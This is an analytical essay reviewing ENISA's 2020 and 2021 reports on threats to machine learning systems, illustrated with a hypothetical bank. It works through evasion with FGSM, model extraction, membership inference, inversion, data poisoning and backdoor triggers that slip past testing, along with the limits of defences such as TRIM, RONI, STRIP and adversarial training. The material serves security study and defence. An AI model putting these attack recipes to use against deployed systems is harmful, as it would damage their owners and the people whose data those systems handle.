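These differences are hard to explain. Wrong labels are a loss of integrity whoever causes them, and ENISA marks integrity for another accidental entry, "Manipulation of labelled data", in which staff delete or modify labels by mistake. It is unclear why confidentiality appears, since nothing in the description of the failure involves revealing information. That description repeats the malicious one word for word, including the passage on adversaries who switch labels intentionally.

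The problem extends beyond this entry. ENISA mentions label alteration in seven rows, under three names and with four combinations of affected properties, so two of the bank's analysts could look up the same incident and reach different conclusions about its impact.

### Entries that overlap

Many of the overlaps arise because ENISA lists causes alongside their effects. Suppose a criminal breaks into the credit reference agency and alters its records, and the bank's model becomes less accurate after training on them. ENISA has separate entries for the compromise of a data provider, data poisoning, reduced data accuracy and the decline in the model's performance. The bank needs to know about all four, but it would be wrong to count these stages of one incident as separate dangers. ENISA also lists the decline in performance only under accidents and failures, although here an attack caused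 it.

Some of the 72 threats in Annex B are weaknesses. Nine have names that begin with "weak", "lack of", "poor" or "inadequate", such as "Weak encryption" and "Lack of documentation". By ENISA's definitions, weak encryption is a vulnerability and data theft is a threat that exploits it, but the annex lists both as threats. ENISA therefore included several vulnerabilities even though it postponed its vulnerability step.

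It makes sense to list accidents and attacks separately because the same number of errors can do more damage in an attack. If careless staff put 500 wrong labels into the bank's records, the errors will probably be spread among many kinds of borrower, while an attacker can put all 500 where they do most damage, for example on loans to self-employed people. ENISA notes that an attacker who knows the target model will look for the most vulnerable labels. But the agency does not separate accidents from attacks consistently. Of the ten threats that appear under both headings, three have identical descriptions, impacts and affected assets in both places. The nefarious activity category includes users who get poor results because they don't understand the model, and the unintentional damage category includes someone who replaces a model "by mistake" with one that contains a backdoor, a hidden way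 to trigger wrong behaviour.

Other entries differ mainly in wording. "Model poisoning" means replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one, possibly through a weakness at a cloud provider. In "Online system manipulation", someone such as a cloud provider replaces the model with a backdoored one. ENISA lists integrity and availability as affected by the first threat, and confidentiality and integrity by the second.

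ENISA uses "Elevation-of-Privilege" differently from STRIDE, where the term means a violation of authorisation. In ENISA's report, it means exploiting a trained model to learn its parameters or to find out whether certain data was in the training set, which is closer to STRIDE's information disclosure. ENISA marks confidentiality and availability as affected. Under a strict reading of its rules, authorisation is affected only when both confidentiality and integrity are, so elevation of privilege would not affect authorisation.

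These overlaps matter little in a workshop where engineers ask whether each threat could affect their system, because a repeated entry takes only a few minutes and may help them notice something they missed. They matter more in incident records. A company that logged its incidents under the names in Annex B could file a labelling error in any of seven rows, and its statistics would mean little. In a study of taxonomies for security incident response teams, ENISA recommended mutually exclusive categories, partly because such teams exchange and search each other's records. The same study criticised existing taxonomies for lacking terms for an incident's impact and for incidents without malicious intent, and ENISA's 2020 list does better on both points.

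### No likelihood or severity

Annex B gives an earthquake, a poisoned model file and poor documentation equal weight. ENISA calls altered inputs that make a model err "one of the most prominent and highly publicized threats", but a well-publicized threat is not necessarily common. The agency comes closer to estimating how common a threat is in the entry on environmental phenomena, where it writes that it has consistently highlighted climate change as the main cause of outages in its reports on telecoms incidents. It had years of incident reports for telecoms but nothing comparable for AI.

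Because the list gives no likelihood or severity, the bank cannot use it to decide how to spend its money. Labelling mistakes may happen every week and do little harm each time, while someone replacing the whole model may be very unlikely but could lead to thousands of bad loans. The bank also has a legal reason to want this information. The GDPR requires security measures in proportion to the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights, as ENISA explains in its pages on data protection.

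ENISA left these estimates out because they depend on the sector and on how an organisation uses its system. An altered input that fools a spam filter lets an advertisement through, whereas one that fools a driverless car could kill someone. In its press release, ENISA presented the list as support for customised risk assessments.

ENISA could still have done more without choosing a sector. The access and skill that an attack requires depend partly on the attack itself, as does whether anyone has made it work outside a laboratory. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which ENISA names among its sources, identified 78 risks in a generic machine learning system and picked out the top ten, according to Mauri and Damiani. Such a ranking might mislead a hospital or a bank in some respects, but it would give a small company with no security specialists somewhere to start.

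Mauri and Damiani scored the threats to the solar energy company with DREAD, which rates each threat from 1 to 10 on its potential damage, how many users it would affect, and how easily an attacker could discover the weakness, carry out the attack, and repeat it. They judged that switching existing labels would take an attacker less effort than adding new records with random labels. They caution that DREAD scores depend heavily on who does the rating, and that experts no longer recommend using the method alone.

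*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate approach. Its tool suggests threats from ENISA's list and two other catalogues, and the user chooses among them because not all are applicable or equally relevant. For each chosen threat, an expert estimates a plausible range for the financial loss and for the number of incidents, and states how confident they are. The tool uses these estimates to build a log-normal distribution for losses, which allows for a few very large ones, and a Poisson distribution for the number of incidents, a standard model for counts of events. It draws from both 100,000 times and reports the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the resulting losses.

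If the bank expected someone to replace its model once in ten years, and each draw stood for one year, about 90% of the draws would contain no incident, so all three percentiles would be zero. The bank would see the rare bad year only in the tool's plot of the probability that losses exceed any given amount. ENISA warned in 2020 about a related mistake. Companies that treat security purely as an economic risk tend to put off spending on it because they assume that incidents are unlikely.

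An organisation can also start with the simpler question of whether a threat is feasible in its own product. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) sets out a method in which defenders break each known attack down into the control over assets that an attacker would need, then check whether anyone could gain that control in the product. Switching the bank's labels, for example, requires permission to edit them. If only two employees have that permission, the bank knows whose accounts to protect, even if it can't estimate how likely the attack is.

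In a later framework, ENISA recommended "dynamic, measurable risk assessments" of both technical threats, such as poisoned data, and social ones, such as bias. It added that realistic protection must account for the sector and how the system is used, and gave the example of energy companies monitoring smart meters.

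## Attacks on machine learning algorithms in the 2021 report

On 14 December 2021 ENISA published its second report, which replaced the previous year's 74 threats with six threats and seven sub-threats. The report also added a grid of common machine learning algorithms to help link each threat to the techniques it concerns. The grid is less successful than the new list, whose threats are much easier to tell apart than the old ones, although some boundaries are still unclear.

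### From 74 threats to six

According to the European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, the 2020 work showed a particular need for algorithms that can withstand manipulated data and other deliberate attacks, which led to the second study. ENISA states that every threat in the new list relates to the 2020 report. It doesn't match the old entries to the new ones, but most of the matches are easy to infer. "Adversarial examples" became evasion. Data poisoning, model poisoning, hidden trigger patterns and altered labels were grouped under poisoning. "Elevation-of-Privilege", which meant using a trained model to learn its parameters or training data, corresponds to the oracle attack.

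The 2021 report reclassifies some threats from the 2020 report as vulnerabilities. "Lack of documentation" becomes a vulnerability that can lead to human error, and failure to comply with regulations becomes one that can lead to malfunctions. Both changes fit ENISA's definitions better.

The list is also shorter because ENISA narrowed its scope. It no longer includes threats to supporting infrastructure, such as floods, damaged hardware and network outages. General security standards cover these, and ENISA tells readers to apply them as well. But the agency does not keep strictly to this limit. One of its examples of a malfunction is an application that is often unavailable because an outside company hosts it with too low a service level. The list therefore covers an outage at the hypothetical bank's hosting company, but not a flood in the bank's own server room that has the same effect.

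ENISA cites 53 works for evasion, 27 for poisoning and 11 for oracle attacks, but only four or five for each of the other three threats. Its own 2020 report is among the works cited for all six. These numbers reflect researchers' interests, not how often attacks happen. ENISA similarly says that classification has more known vulnerabilities than other kinds of learning because it is more popular.

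### Ten stages and thirteen entries

ENISA shortened the lifecycle from twelve stages to ten: data collection, data cleaning, data pre-processing, model design, model training, model testing, optimisation (tuning), model evaluation, model deployment and monitoring. It dropped the business stages that began and ended the 2020 version and made feature selection part of pre-processing. Transfer learning no longer has its own stage and appears only as an example of how an unsafe model can get into a project. ENISA mentions disposing of systems in the same chapter, but the lifecycle still has no stage for it.

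For each threat and sub-threat, ENISA marks the stages at which it is likely to occur.

| Threat | Sub-threat | Meaning | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | | Altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output | Monitoring |
| | Adversarial examples crafted in white or grey box conditions | Using knowledge of the model to calculate the alteration | Monitoring |
| Oracle | | Querying a model to learn about the model or its training data | Monitoring |
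| Poisoning | | Corrupting data or the model to change how the model behaves | All except testing and evaluation |
| | Label modification | Corrupting the labels of training data | Collection, cleaning, pre-processing, training |
| Model or data disclosure | | Information about the model or its data leaks | All ten |
| | Data disclosure | The data that the algorithm handles leaks | All ten |
| | Model disclosure | The model's parameters leak | The seven from design onwards |
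| Compromise of application components | | An attacker gets into a library or tool that the application needs | All ten |
| Failure or malfunction | | The application stops working or works badly | Deployment, monitoring |
| | Human error | Someone's mistake causes a malfunction | All ten |
| | Denial of service | Badly formatted or specially built inputs stop or slow the application | Monitoring |
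| | Incident not reported | A team keeps a security incident to itself | All ten |

Four entries are marked only at the monitoring stage. This late placement makes sense because all four require a finished model that accepts inputs. The stage's name is a little misleading, because these attacks exploit the model's ordinary use. ENISA has no stage for daily operation, so monitoring covers it. The marks also leave out an attacker's preparations. If a bank plans to use a publicly available model, an attacker can download the same model and work out altered inputs before the bank deploys it.

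ENISA marks poisoning at eight stages. Deployment fits an attacker who swaps the model file, and monitoring fits a system that continues to learn from new data. ENISA does not mark poisoning at testing and evaluation, which is consistent with its definition, because altering the bank's test records does not change the model itself. However, this means that none of the six threats clearly covers such an attack.

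Five entries have marks at every stage. This is probably right for stolen data or a tampered library, since either can happen at any time, but it doesn't help a team decide when to act. Human error has ten marks, while failure or malfunction, the threat it belongs to, has only two. ENISA may mean that an early mistake can cause a malfunction later, but so can other early problems, such as a badly chosen supplier.

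### A grid of 40 algorithms

ENISA describes its taxonomy of 40 common algorithms as non-exhaustive in both the report and *Artificial Intelligence*, the news item announcing it. The annex with the full grid has 42 rows, and ENISA doesn't explain the difference.

Each row gives the algorithm's main domain, which is computer vision, language and speech processing, or "classic data science" (mainly work on tables of figures). It also gives the type of data, which can be images, video, text, time series (measurements in time order) or structured data, such as a table of loans. The learning paradigm is supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. ENISA defines reinforcement learning as an agent learning by trial and error from feedback on its own actions.

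The last two fields matter more directly for security. ENISA defines an algorithm as fully explainable if people can identify which inputs matter most to the trained model and explain why a particular input led to a particular output. "Accuracy provided" records whether the algorithm returns a probability with its answer. The rows below are a selection.

| Algorithm | Main domain | Data type | Learning paradigm | Explainable | Gives probability |
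|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Classic data science | Structured | Supervised: regression | Fully | Blank |
| Random forests | Classic data science | Structured | Supervised: classification, regression | Globally | Blank |
| Convolutional neural network | Vision, language and speech | Image, video, text, time series | Supervised: classification | No | Yes |
| K-means | Classic data science | Structured | Unsupervised: clustering | Blank | Blank |
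| MobileNet | All three | All five | Unsupervised: clustering | Blank | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model | "Structured data", language and speech | Structured, time series, text | Reinforcement learning | Blank | Yes |
| Adam | Classic data science | Structured | "Optimisation" | Blank | Blank |

ENISA puts MobileNet in the wrong place in its grid. MobileNet is a neural network that needs relatively little computing power, and developers normally train it on labelled images, so it belongs under supervised classification. ENISA's only source for it is a paper on a different network, EfficientNet. The error was visible within the report, because ENISA tags that paper as image classification in its reference list and uses it to place EfficientNet under supervised classification in the grid.

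ENISA also misclassifies hidden Markov models as reinforcement learning. These models estimate a hidden sequence from an observed one, such as words from sounds. They have no agent, actions or reward, so they don't meet ENISA's own definition of reinforcement learning. The name may have caused the confusion, because researchers often describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes, which are a different kind of model.

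Adam, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent are algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters during training. They fit the strict sense of "algorithm" that ENISA used in 2020 better than most of the other rows do. But they are not alternatives to the other entries. A team might train a convolutional neural network with Adam, so one system would occupy two rows. Evasion attacks apply to the network but not to Adam, because Adam makes no predictions.

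The last two fields have many gaps. ENISA filled in explainability only for supervised algorithms, and 24 of the 42 rows are blank. It says that Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, provides a probability, although the method estimates the future reward of an action. For decision trees and random forests the field is blank, yet common software for both reports probabilities. (ENISA's odd classification of the language model GPT-3 belongs with the larger question of generative models.)

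These errors do limited damage because ENISA makes little use of the grid. It promises to link threats to the algorithms, but its table of threats gives only definitions and stages. The one explicit link is a note that label modification is specific to supervised learning. To find others, a reader must look up the works cited for a threat in another annex and see which data types and kinds of learning ENISA assigned to them. Even the explicit link can mislead, because the grid lists MobileNet as unsupervised and a team using it could wrongly conclude that altered labels cannot harm that model.

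### Evasion

ENISA compares evasion to an optical illusion for the algorithm. The model itself stays as it was, and the attacker changes only what goes into it. The report names one technique for calculating the change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), without explaining it. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. J measures the model's error, given its parameters θ, the input x and the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows, for each value in the input, how the error would change if that value rose slightly. The method keeps only the sign of each of these numbers and moves every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error.

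A small example shows the effect. Suppose the bank has a simple filter for fraudulent applications. It uses three values, each scaled so that zero is the average of past applications: the amount requested, the age of the customer's account and the number of recent applications to other lenders. The weights are 2, −1 and 3, and the filter then subtracts 0.5. A score above zero means that the bank blocks the application. A fraudster's application has the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is

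2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.6

and the bank blocks it. The correct answer here is "fraud", so the filter's error grows as the score falls. The fraudster should therefore move each value against the sign of its weight. With ε at 0.15, that means asking for a little less, using a slightly older account and making fewer applications elsewhere. The values become 0.35, 0.35 and −0.05:

2 × 0.35 − 1 × 0.35 + 3 × (−0.05) − 0.5 = −0.3

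The application now passes. Each value moved only 0.15, but the effects add up, so the score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.9.

With more inputs, the changes can be much smaller. A photograph of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 10,000 inputs. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and the attacker shifts each pixel by 1% of the brightness range in the harmful direction, the score changes by 10. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.1. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against a calculated change that a person would hardly notice. Neural networks aren't linear like the bank's filter, but near any given input they are often close enough to linear for the method to work.

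The attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient. Security researchers call full knowledge of a model "white box" and partial knowledge "grey box", and the only sub-threat ENISA lists under evasion covers both. ENISA explains in a footnote that an attacker without any such knowledge can train their own model on similar data, build altered inputs against it and try them on the real one. Whether the inputs work on both models depends on how similar the two designs are.

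ENISA defines evasion as finding "small perturbations leading to large modification" of a model's outputs. In 2020 it described adversarial examples as changes that the human eye cannot perceive. It was right to drop that condition, because many of the studies it cites concern malicious software, which people don't identify by eye. But the word "small" doesn't fit ENISA's example of someone projecting images onto a house to make a driverless car brake suddenly.

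The definition also doesn't refer to the correct answer. If an honest customer's score is 0.01, a trivial correction to the form can bring it below zero and reverse the decision, as with any threshold. This is evasion only if the correct answer stays the same and the model gets it wrong. Outright lies are harder to classify. A borrower who invents a salary also gets a wrong answer from the bank's loan model, but an experienced loan officer with the same form would probably make the same mistake. The word "small" helps by excluding this kind of fraud.

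### Oracle attacks

An oracle here is something that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs. *Odyssey* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, also uses the term, with separate headings for poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks. ENISA mentions three kinds of oracle attack (model extraction, membership inference and inversion) but doesn't explain how they differ.

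In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it. If the bank's filter returned its score to anyone who submitted an application, four queries would be enough to copy the whole filter. With all three values at zero, the score is −0.5, the number that the filter adds at the end. With the first value at 1 and the others at zero, the score is 1.5, so the first weight is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Doing the same for the second and third values gives scores of −1.5 and 2.5, so their weights are −1 and 3. If the filter returned a probability calculated from the score in the standard way, the attacker could convert it back to the score and do the same. If it returned only "blocked" or "passed", the attacker would need many more queries to search for the points where the answer changes. A large neural network has far too many parameters for this arithmetic, so attackers usually collect many inputs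 and outputs and train an imitation on them.

ENISA notes that oracle attacks can help attackers prepare evasion or poisoning. For example, a fraudster who has extracted the filter's weights can calculate the shift of 0.15 without inside help.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This works because many models are more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. An attacker can learn to recognise the difference by training similar models on their own data, where they know which records were included. Suppose the bank's loan model gives a probability above 95% for 60% of its training records and for 20% of other records. If half of the people on the attacker's list were in the training data, a person with such a result has a 75% chance of having been in it. If only one in a hundred was,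 the chance is about 3%, so the attack can fail even when the model leaks information.

The harm also depends on the dataset. Learning that someone is among 50,000 past borrowers may be of little use. But if the bank had trained the model only on customers in debt counselling, membership alone would reveal that the person was in counselling, which is sensitive information.

Inversion works back from an output to an input. An attacker who knows the filter's weights, a customer's score of 0.6 and the first two values (0.5 and 0.2) can solve for the third:

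(0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.1

This reveals how many loans the customer has recently applied for elsewhere. An attacker can target a face recognition system by starting with a blank image and adjusting it until the system identifies it as a certain person with high confidence. The result tends to resemble an average of that person's training photographs more than any one of them.

ENISA describes inversion as a way of obtaining information about training data. This fits the face example better than the filter example, where the customer may never have been in the training data. Extraction mainly harms the model's owner, whereas membership inference and inversion harm the people whose data the system handles. Because ENISA gives all three attacks a single entry, an organisation has to work out for itself whom each one harms.

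### Poisoning

A single false record may be enough to poison the model that predicts house prices from floor area. Suppose training minimises the sum of the squared errors and the data consists of 99 houses of 100 square metres, each sold for €300,000. The parameter is then €3,000 per square metre. If an attacker adds a false record of a 1,000-square-metre house sold for €1 million, the parameter falls to about €1,995, and the estimate for an 80-square-metre house falls from €240,000 to about €160,000. One record in a hundred can have this effect because squaring makes an error on a very large house count for much more. A check for implausible records would find this one, so a careful attacker would spread the distortion over several records that look normal.

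In ENISA's example of poisoning, which is also an example of label modification, an attacker gives an image recognition algorithm a massive number of dog pictures labelled as cats. ENISA is right that an attacker cannot do this to a clustering algorithm, which has no labels. In reinforcement learning, however, an attacker could falsify the rewards, which have a similar function to labels, and ENISA has no sub-threat for that.

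ENISA mentions two aims of poisoning, sabotaging the results and inserting a backdoor. Sabotage is much easier to notice because it makes the model worse in general, so accuracy will fall on the bank's 10,000 test records if they are clean. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. For example, the attacker might add 500 loans of exactly €7,777 to the training data, all labelled "repaid". A model flexible enough to single out one amount, such as a decision tree, can learn that such loans are always safe, and an accomplice then applies for €7,777. The test records probably contain hardly any loans of that amount, so the model passes the test. The filter with three weights couldn't learn this rule, because its score can only rise or fall steadily with the amount.

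Label modification, the sub-threat ENISA chose, is a method that can serve either sabotage or backdoors, so it would have been more useful to make those two the sub-threats. ENISA does distinguish them when it discusses defences, noting that enlarging the training dataset works better against sabotage than against backdoors.

### Disclosure, compromised components and failures

The other three threats would apply to almost any software. One of them, model or data disclosure, covers leaks. ENISA's causes include weak access control, mistakes by the project team and contracts with suppliers whose security is poor. A cause more typical of machine learning is that one organisation sometimes owns the data while another builds the model, so sensitive records have to leave their owner before training can begin.

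In a footnote, ENISA acknowledges that oracle attacks could count as a form of disclosure and says it separated the two to represent both fairly. Its example of disclosure makes the separation harder to maintain, because it describes a model whose outputs are so detailed that they give away its configuration, which is the weakness an oracle attacker exploits. ENISA also lists "Too much information about the model given in its outputs" as a vulnerability behind both. A workable rule would be to call it an oracle attack when someone learns a secret by querying the model, and disclosure when the secret gets out in any other way, such as through a stolen file. ENISA's example would then be an oracle attack. The separation is still useful because an oracle attack requires a working model, while a file can leak much earlier.

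ENISA's example of a compromised component is an open-source library that developers use to build the algorithm. This threat overlaps with poisoning when the component is itself a model. If a bank downloads a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor, it has used an unsafe component, but ENISA lists the use of unsafe models among the vulnerabilities behind poisoning. Its sources on poisoning include a paper on backdoors in the machine learning supply chain.

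Failure or malfunction is the most loosely defined of the six threats. ENISA excludes cases in which the algorithm is not accurate enough for the situations it encounters. Yet it names bias as a vulnerability behind this threat, and a biased model can run without interruption while producing unfair decisions about applicants. The annex that matches vulnerabilities with controls also lists "Lack of consideration of real-life conditions in training the model". This is a common cause of insufficient accuracy, so the annex covers cases that the definition excludes.

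One sub-threat of failure, denial of service, combines two different problems. Data in the wrong format can crash the software, and this can easily happen by accident. A sponge example is an input deliberately built to make the model compute for as long as possible, so that other users have to wait. The attack works only if the amount of computing depends on the input. The bank's filter does the same three multiplications for every application, so nobody can slow it down this way. A language model first splits text into pieces, and unusual strings of letters may produce many more pieces than ordinary words of the same length. If the model compares every piece with every other, twice as many pieces mean about four times as many comparisons.

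ENISA reasonably classifies sponge examples under failure, because the model's answer may be correct but arrive late. However, it lists the same vulnerability, "Use of uncontrolled data", for both sponge examples and badly formatted input, and a format check would not stop a sponge example that is valid text.

The sub-threat of an unreported incident hardly belongs on a list of threats to algorithms. It concerns a project team that doesn't inform the organisation's security staff of an incident, which could happen with any kind of software. By ENISA's own definitions it is closer to a vulnerability, since failing to report does harm only if something else has already gone wrong. Mentioning it is still useful in practice. ENISA writes that security has not been a priority for data science teams for many years, and a poisoned model may stay in use longer if the people who notice something strange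 tell nobody. But the definition applies only where the organisation has made reporting mandatory, so a company without such a rule could not, strictly speaking, face this threat.

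## Security controls in the 2021 report and how well they hold up

ENISA lists 37 security controls against its six threats and gives practical examples for most of the controls. The report makes it easy to find measures against a given threat. The examples are its weakest part, because researchers had broken some of the techniques in them years before the report came out.

### From a threat to a working measure

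Annex B of the 2021 report lists the vulnerabilities behind each threat and matches each vulnerability with one or more controls. Annex C gives examples of how to implement the controls. Most examples for ordinary controls come from general security standards, while most examples for controls specific to machine learning come from research papers.

The hypothetical bank could start with defenses against poisoning. One vulnerability that enables these attacks is "Poor access rights management", and the matching control is role-based access control, which gives employees only the permissions their jobs require. Annex C adds separation of duties, which could mean that the person at the bank who labels the loans cannot also approve the labels.

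One vulnerability can contribute to several threats. Poor access rights management, for example, appears under five of the 13 threats and sub-threats, so fixing it would reduce all five.

### The 37 controls by type

ENISA sorts the controls into three types. It marks the lifecycle stages at which an organisation can apply each one.

| Type | Controls | Marked at all ten stages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
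| Organisational | 11 | 11 | Role-based access control, documentation, compliance with data security requirements |
| Technical | 10 (two of them sub-controls) | 7 | Risk analysis, checks on software components, cleaning the training data |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | 4 | Adversarial training, differential privacy, federated learning |
| Total | 37 | 22 | |

Most of the organisational controls extend existing rules to machine learning. Nine of the 11 definitions begin with a phrase such as "As all applications" or "As for all projects". This is sensible advice. For example, a bank that backs up its databases should also back up its models.

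ENISA divides the types of control loosely. It counts risk analysis and suppliers' security requirements as technical, although its example for suppliers is writing security into contracts. It also counts staff awareness training as specific to machine learning. Annex B lists this training under six of the 13 threats and sub-threats, more than any other control.

### Poisoning from start to finish

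Annex B lists 11 vulnerabilities behind poisoning and 13 controls against them.

| Vulnerability | Control | Type | Example in Annex C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model easy to poison | Choose a more resilient model design | Specific | Bagging, TRIM |
| | Maintain security levels over time | Specific | Regular audits |
| | Assess the exposure level of the model | Technical | None |
| Lack of data for robustness | Enlarge the training dataset | Specific | Data augmentation |
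| Poor access rights management | Role-based access control | Organisational | Separation of duties |
| Poor data management | Comply with data security requirements | Organisational | Data classification |
| Undefined indicators of proper functioning | Define and monitor indicators | Technical | Dashboard |
| Lack of consideration of attacks | Make staff aware of attacks | Specific | Training sessions |
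| Use of uncontrolled data | Control all data | Technical | RONI, human review |
| Use of unsafe data or models | Use reliable sources | Technical | Review of connections to external systems |
| Lack of control for poisoning | Check the model after evaluation | Specific | STRIP |
| No detection of poisoned samples | Clean the training dataset | Technical | Data sanitisation, RONI |
| Weak access protection | Comply with identity and access policies | Organisational | Multi-factor authentication |

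The house-price model makes several techniques in the last column easier to judge. In that model, one false record among 100, showing a 1,000-square-metre house sold for €1 million, cut the estimate for an 80-square-metre house from €240,000 to about €160,000.

TRIM fits a regression model, drops the records with the largest errors, and fits it again. The first fit gives about €1,995 per square metre, which is wrong by about €100,500 for each genuine house and about €995,000 for the false one. TRIM drops the false record, and the next fit returns the correct €3,000. The user has to estimate how many records are false, and an attacker can make false records whose errors are no larger than those of real ones.

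Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their answers. If the developer trains 101 models on 20 records each, drawn at random with replacement, about 18 of the models will be trained on the false record. The average estimate is about €215,000, but the median, the middle estimate in order of size, is still €240,000. If the attacker inserts five such records, about 64 of the models will be trained on at least one, and the median will be wrong too. The defence works only while most of the models are trained without false records, and it multiplies the work of training.

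In RONI ("reject on negative impact"), the developer trains the model with and without a suspicious record and discards the record if it makes the model worse on trusted data. RONI would catch the false house, but it would probably miss the backdoor in the earlier loan example, because the 500 loans of €7,777 hardly change the model's answers on ordinary loans. It is also slow, since testing each of the bank's 50,000 loans separately would mean training the model about 50,000 times.

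Data augmentation dilutes false records by adding more good ones. Ten times as many genuine houses would bring the estimate back up to about €225,000. But if the developer makes the extra records by copying the whole dataset, the false record is copied too and the estimate doesn't improve. ENISA also warns that the sources used to enlarge a dataset must be reliable.

### Checking a finished model with STRIP

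The control that checks the model itself relies on STRIP, a technique for image classifiers. ENISA describes it as disturbing the inputs and observing how random the predictions become. To apply it to the 2020 report's surveillance camera, with its hidden pattern on a T-shirt, a tester would blend one photograph with each of 100 others. The model's predictions vary across the blends if the photograph is normal, but if it contains the hidden pattern, the model keeps predicting "policeman" because the pattern overrides everything else.

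Entropy measures this randomness:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In a simplified version of the test, pᵢ is the share of blends that the model assigns to class i. If the model divides the blends equally among four classes, the entropy is 2 bits. If it labels them all "policeman", the entropy is 0, and the tester should be suspicious.

The test finds a backdoor only if one of the photographs contains the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may have no such photograph before the model goes into use, so the test suits live inputs better. ENISA recommends repeating the check regularly after launch but assigns the control only to the evaluation stage. It warns in a footnote that STRIP can be very slow and may be infeasible for large datasets. With 100 blends per photograph, testing 10,000 photographs requires a million predictions.

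The technique is hard to apply to the bank's loans. Blending photographs can leave a printed pattern visible, but changing a loan amount from €7,777 to €7,900 removes the trigger. To keep the trigger, the bank would have to alter the other columns and leave the amount alone, which it has no reason to do unless it already suspects the amount.

### Errors in the tables

The stage marks do little to help a project manager decide what to do in a given month, because 22 of the 37 controls are marked for every stage. This is partly because ENISA says that organisations should generally deploy controls throughout the lifecycle.

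Some of the narrower marks are doubtful. ENISA marks adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, at data collection, cleaning and pre-processing, but not at model training. Altered inputs prepared entirely in advance would have to be calculated against an earlier model. The new model would have different weak points, so developers usually calculate new inputs throughout training. ENISA's definition of modifying inputs refers to training and deployment, but its marks for that control are at pre-processing and monitoring.

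The main list of vulnerabilities also differs from Annex B, which has three entries that the main list does not give under the same threats. Two of them, a failure to consider possible attacks and the lack of a process for keeping components secure, are under evasion. ENISA printed the second of these in the controls column, which looks like an editing slip. The third, a failure to consider real-life conditions in training, is under failure or malfunction. The main list also gives one evasion entry twice.

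ENISA matches controls to vulnerabilities inconsistently in places. When a model's outputs reveal too much about it, ENISA usually recommends reducing the information the model gives. Under data disclosure, however, it recommends staff awareness for this vulnerability and lists reducing the information two rows lower, next to a different one.

Annex C has the most serious gaps. It gives neither an example nor a reference for two controls, assessing how exposed a model is and ensuring that it is resilient to its operating environment. It gives references but no example for two more, federated learning and the choice of less easily transferable models. The control on detecting and responding to incidents has the same four examples as the control on cyber-resilience, covering business continuity, disaster recovery, backups and public relations. None of them concerns detection, although ENISA's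 definition of the incident control includes collecting logs and configuring systems to spot attacks.

The example for using reliable sources doesn't fit the control's definition either. ENISA's definition concerns whether the contributors to a public image library can be trusted, but the example in Annex C is a review of the organisation's connections to external systems. Using reliable sources is also the only control that Annex B lists specifically for label modification, yet a bank employee who switches labels works inside a source that the bank already considers reliable.

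### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer shows the model altered inputs together with the correct answers. The aim is to find parameters θ that keep the error small even under the worst permitted change δ:

minimise over θ: average of [ max J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε

J is the model's error, x the input and y the correct answer, as in the formula for calculating an attack.

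The bank's fraud filter shows why this can reduce accuracy. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, so shifting each input by 0.15 can lower the score by up to 0.9. The bank blocks scores above zero. To be sure of still blocking the same applications after such a shift, it would have to block every score above −0.9. It would then turn away an honest customer with a score of −0.4. Training on altered applications can find a better compromise because it can also change the weights. The number of recent applications to other lenders, which has a weight of 3, accounts for half of the possible drop, so the filter might come to rely on it less.

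Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. If the developer calculates each altered input in ten steps, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary training update, training takes roughly 11 times as long. A robust model may also need to be much larger, which makes the relative increase in computation "even more extreme", according to a footnote in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). ENISA doesn't mention these demands in its definition of the control, but one of the papers it cites there is titled *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*.

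The protection also depends on which input changes the developer expected. Training against small shifts in every pixel may not help a driverless car when somebody projects an image onto a house, ENISA's example of evasion. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, note that despite many studies, no known algorithm produces models that behave correctly on all altered inputs.

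### Modifying inputs and detecting attacks

ENISA suggests adding random noise to inputs so that attackers find it harder to understand and manipulate the model. Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the filter's three values whenever an application arrives. The score then varies with a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(2² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 0.37

The fraudster's altered application, with a score of −0.3, would now fail about 21% of the time, as would an honest application with the same score. ENISA anticipates this drawback in a footnote, saying that modifications should not affect performance on harmless inputs too much.

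The noise also gives a fraudster a chance of getting through by resubmitting the same application. The unaltered application scores 0.6, and the bank always blocks it without noise but lets it through about 5% of the time with noise. If the fraudster can submit it 20 times and the noise is different each time, the chance that at least one gets through is about 67%.

Noise-based defences can make neural networks look more robust than they are, because noise disrupts the calculations that attackers use to find a harmful change. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, write that this disruption is often the main reason these defences seem robust, and that the models are still vulnerable to stronger or specially designed attacks. Researchers had been using a list of five warning signs to rule the problem out. Popovic and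 colleagues argue that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still seem robust mostly because of the disruption.

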